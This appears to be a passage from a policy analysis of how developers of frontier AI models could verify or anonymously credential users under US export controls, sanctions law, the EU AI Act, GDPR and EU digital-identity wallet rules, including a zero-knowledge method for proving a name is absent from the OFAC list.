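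The rules that Commerce did adopt also deal with chips. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows some chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a further restriction, adopted in November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One tester's prompts use far less than that, and the rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on who its employees are.

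The November rule also removed the export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* had relied on that category in 2025 when it warned cloud providers about training models for foreign-headquartered customers.

### When Commerce treated a prompt as an export

For 18 days in June 2026, Commerce did regulate the use of finished models. Anthropic received the order on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response. The order required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*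 (2026). It then lifted all the controls, and access began returning on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in June, would have given the department explicit power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

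Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the best argument for the order, that access to a model amounts to releasing the technology because a rival can copy the model through distillation. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet export rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's narrower theory that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to build a controlled item. A developer's duty would then depend on the prompt as well as the user. Because Commerce withdrew the order without settling these questions, it could try again.

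A passport-based credential could have helped Anthropic comply with the order, but imperfectly. Export rules count permanent residents as US persons, so a Canadian with a green card could lawfully have used Fable but could not have proved US citizenship. When a rule depends on which foreign country a person is from, the department looks at their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, but someone with two passports could present the more convenient one unless the issuer had checked for others.

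Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns companies that the restriction could also cover internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the model. Even if the tester's firm proved that its administrator was American, a foreign colleague's question could reach the model through a shared tool. Each employee would need a credential, or the firm would have to take responsibility for everyone who uses the connection.

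### Partners chosen by name

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to select those partners. The order doesn't require developers to identify users, and it states that this part doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

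Developers may feel less free than the text suggests. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the government had not published the framework by mid-October. Mayer Brown describes one developer that, at the government's request, limited a June release to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Such a scheme identifies organisations by name but could still leave their employees anonymous.

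### Can a developer choose not to know?

An anonymous check might look like a way to avoid awkward facts. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company wilfully avoids the facts. This definition matters for the November chip rule, which applies to exporters with knowledge of how a data centre will use the chips.

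A developer that requires proof of the relevant fact from a careful issuer should be in a better legal position than one that never asks. Ignoring later evidence to the contrary would be much harder to defend. Suppose a user proves that their employer's parent company isn't headquartered in China, then pastes in internal documents from a Chinese state-owned firm. If the developer's staff saw those documents and did nothing, the valid proof would be a weak defense.

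### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to identify users. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. The code doesn't define vetting, so a developer could argue that a proof from a trusted issuer qualifies.

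Unlinkable requests might be harder to defend under the code than hidden names. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the company's safety measures under the code and also serves as its safety framework under a Californian law. OpenAI uses classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations to find out whether a model needs further safeguards. Most of these methods can work when users are known only by pseudonyms, but an investigation is much less useful if the developer can't tell which requests came from the same user.

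### What the GDPR lets a developer collect

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for the company's purpose, a principle called data minimisation. The EU's Court of Justice applied this strictly in January 2025, when it found that a French railway company didn't need to know whether customers were "Mr" or "Ms" to sell them tickets.

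A developer also needs a legal ground to copy passports. It can't treat a US sanctions or export rule as a "legal obligation", because under the GDPR only duties in EU or member state law count. It would probably rely on its "legitimate interests" in preventing misuse. In a 2023 case against Meta, the court held that this ground fails if the company could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. The test is stricter for face scans used to identify people, and a developer would usually need the user's explicit consent.

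The "just as effectively" condition matters most for anonymous credentials. If a credential screened testers as well as a passport check did, a developer would struggle to justify keeping the passport check. The developer could reply that a credential is less effective because the developer can't question an anonymous tester's employer or trace an account that is selling access. This is convincing for the most dangerous tier, but much less so for a tier that only reduces refusals on routine defensive work. For now, the developer can also simply answer that no issuer offers a suitable credential.

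The GDPR still applies to a developer that stops collecting names. Data can be personal if the company holding them has reasonable means of identifying someone, and researchers have matched online writing to named people for a few dollars each. Prompts would therefore often remain personal data even with a perfect credential. But Article 11 removes one possible reason to collect names, because a company that doesn't need to identify people for its own purposes doesn't have to collect extra information just to comply with the GDPR.

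The United States has no equivalent federal law. California requires larger businesses to limit their collection of personal data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a face scan.

### The wallet's right to a pseudonym

EU wallet law goes further than the GDPR. Under Article 5b of the digital identity regulation, as amended in 2024, a company that accepts the wallet must register the data it intends to request and may not ask for anything else. It also may not refuse a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires it to identify the user. No such law seems to apply to ordinary use of an AI model, so a developer that accepted the wallet would have difficulty requiring a name just because of its own policy.

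This right protects people only at companies that accept the wallet, and OpenAI and Anthropic currently refuse digital IDs. From late 2027, businesses in sectors such as banking and energy will have to accept wallets when they need strong authentication, but the regulation doesn't list AI developers as a group. It also doesn't guarantee that each person has only one pseudonym per service, which a developer would need to make a ban last.

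Article 5a forbids issuers from tracking what people do with their credentials, and requires the wallet's technical framework to "enable" techniques that ensure unlinkability where identification isn't needed. A government can argue that the framework enables these techniques even if its first wallet doesn't use them. Most countries are also behind schedule on their first wallet.

### What sanctions law forbids

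OFAC, the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, publishes a list of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with. The restrictions also apply to companies that are at least 50% owned by listed people, even if the company itself isn't listed. Other programmes restrict most dealings with whole places, such as Iran and North Korea, where most residents aren't on any list. Harvard Law Review notes that the Russia sanctions also cover certain cloud-based services.

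Proving that a tester is not on the sanctions list would therefore cover only part of the duty. The tester would also have to prove where they live and that no listed person owns their employer.

Congress has exempted "informational materials" such as books from sanctions, but a developer may not be able to rely on that exemption for a model's answers. Harvard Law Review describes the exemption as covering material that already exists, and a model writes its answer only after the user asks for it.

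OFAC doesn't prescribe a screening method, so a cryptographic one might be acceptable. But it expects companies to use the information they have. In 2020 the digital wallet company BitGo paid $98,830 to settle allegations that it had served users in places such as Crimea and Iran. BitGo had recorded users' IP addresses for security but hadn't used them to check for sanctions. So if an intermediary hides a tester's IP address from the developer, the intermediary should block connections from sanctioned places itself.

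### Proving that a name is absent

Wallets could prove that a name is not on the list if someone used a hash function to turn each listed name into a number and published the numbers in order. Suppose the list contains 210, 480 and 733 (real hashes are far longer) and the tester's name hashes to 512. The wallet proves in zero knowledge that 480 and 733 are neighbours on the published list and that the tester's number, which stays hidden, lies between them.

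This handles changes to the list well, because the wallet can make a new proof against the updated list without going back to the issuer. A new US listing normally takes effect as soon as OFAC publishes it. A weekly pass would not reflect listings published after it was issued, so the developer would need a new proof each day or at the start of each session.

Similar names are a much bigger problem. "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" produce unrelated hashes, so a listed person whose passport uses a different spelling would pass. Ordinary screening software looks for near matches, and OFAC's own search tool scores each one but lets the user decide what score is worrying. A proof could include this kind of calculation, but it would have to compare the tester with thousands of names and aliases. It would also block innocent people. If 2% of 10,000 testers had names close enough to match, someone who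 can see their identities would have to check the dates and places of birth of those 200 people against the list.

Checking passport numbers wouldn't solve the problem, since OFAC doesn't have a number for everyone it lists and a person can get a new passport.

US rules require companies to keep records of transactions covered by sanctions for ten years. A developer could store the proofs cheaply. If each of 10,000 testers sent one 300-kilobyte proof a day, they would take up 3 gigabytes a day, or about 11 terabytes over the ten years. But the proofs would show only that somebody had passed, so the developer couldn't tell OFAC whether it had served a particular person in 2026. The issuer might be able to say whether it had given that person a credential, but it would have to keep its identity records for years, which would make a breach more harmful.

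The developer would also remain liable for mistakes. OFAC can impose civil penalties on a company that neither knew nor had reason to know that its customer was under sanctions. A careful screening system can reduce the penalty, so a proof from a good issuer should help but wouldn't be a complete defence. EU sanctions rules are usually more lenient towards a company that didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking them. So an anonymous credential carries less legal risk under EU sanctions than under US sanctions.

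### Could the issuer carry the duty?

An issuer that knows the tester's name can do what the proof can't. It can look for similar spellings, clear people who share a name with someone on the list, and screen all its members again whenever OFAC adds an entry. The developer would then receive only a recent proof that the tester had passed. Some possible issuers already do part of this work:

| Issuer | What it already has reason to check | What it lacks |
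|---|---|---|
| Bank | Identity and sanctions, under banking law | Knowledge of whether the customer is a security tester |
| US employer | Sanctions, and each employee's right to work in the US | Independence from the applicant |
| Professional body | Qualifications, plus sanctions if it deals with US members or money | Usually, staff who do sanctions screening |
| Identity vendor | Whatever its contract requires | A legal duty to users or regulators that matches the developer's |

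A bank and a professional body could divide the work, with the bank signing "screened today" and the professional body signing "security tester".

Cryptocurrency offers a precedent for the technology. Xiong and colleagues designed their KYC scheme for companies that exchange or hold crypto-assets, and each company can adapt the access policy as regulations change. These companies are already legally required to know their customers, so it is clear who must answer to the regulator, but AI has no equivalent class of regulated issuers.

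Banking law shows how a government could protect a developer that relies on someone else's identity checks. A US bank can let another regulated financial institution check a customer's identity. The bank isn't responsible for that institution's mistakes if its reliance was reasonable and the institution has signed a contract and certifies its checks every year. EU law also lets banks rely on each other's checks, but it holds the relying bank finally responsible. The US rule would suit an AI developer better, but it covers identity checks rather than sanctions, and AI developers aren't financial institutions. Treasury or Congress would have to extend similar protection to them.

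The simplest arrangement under current law is for the developer to know the tester's firm but not the tester. The developer can screen the firm by name, and an American firm has its own duty not to employ someone under sanctions. The firm would issue credentials to its staff and investigate any problems. This gives up the firm's anonymity and doesn't help freelancers.

An issuer in another country could complicate an investigation. Suppose OFAC suspects that a listed person used the cyber model with a credential from a German professional body. The developer doesn't know the user's name. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a US order requiring the professional body to disclose it is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The body might find another lawful ground for disclosing the name, but until it did, the developer could face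 a penalty without being able to find out whether it had served the suspect.
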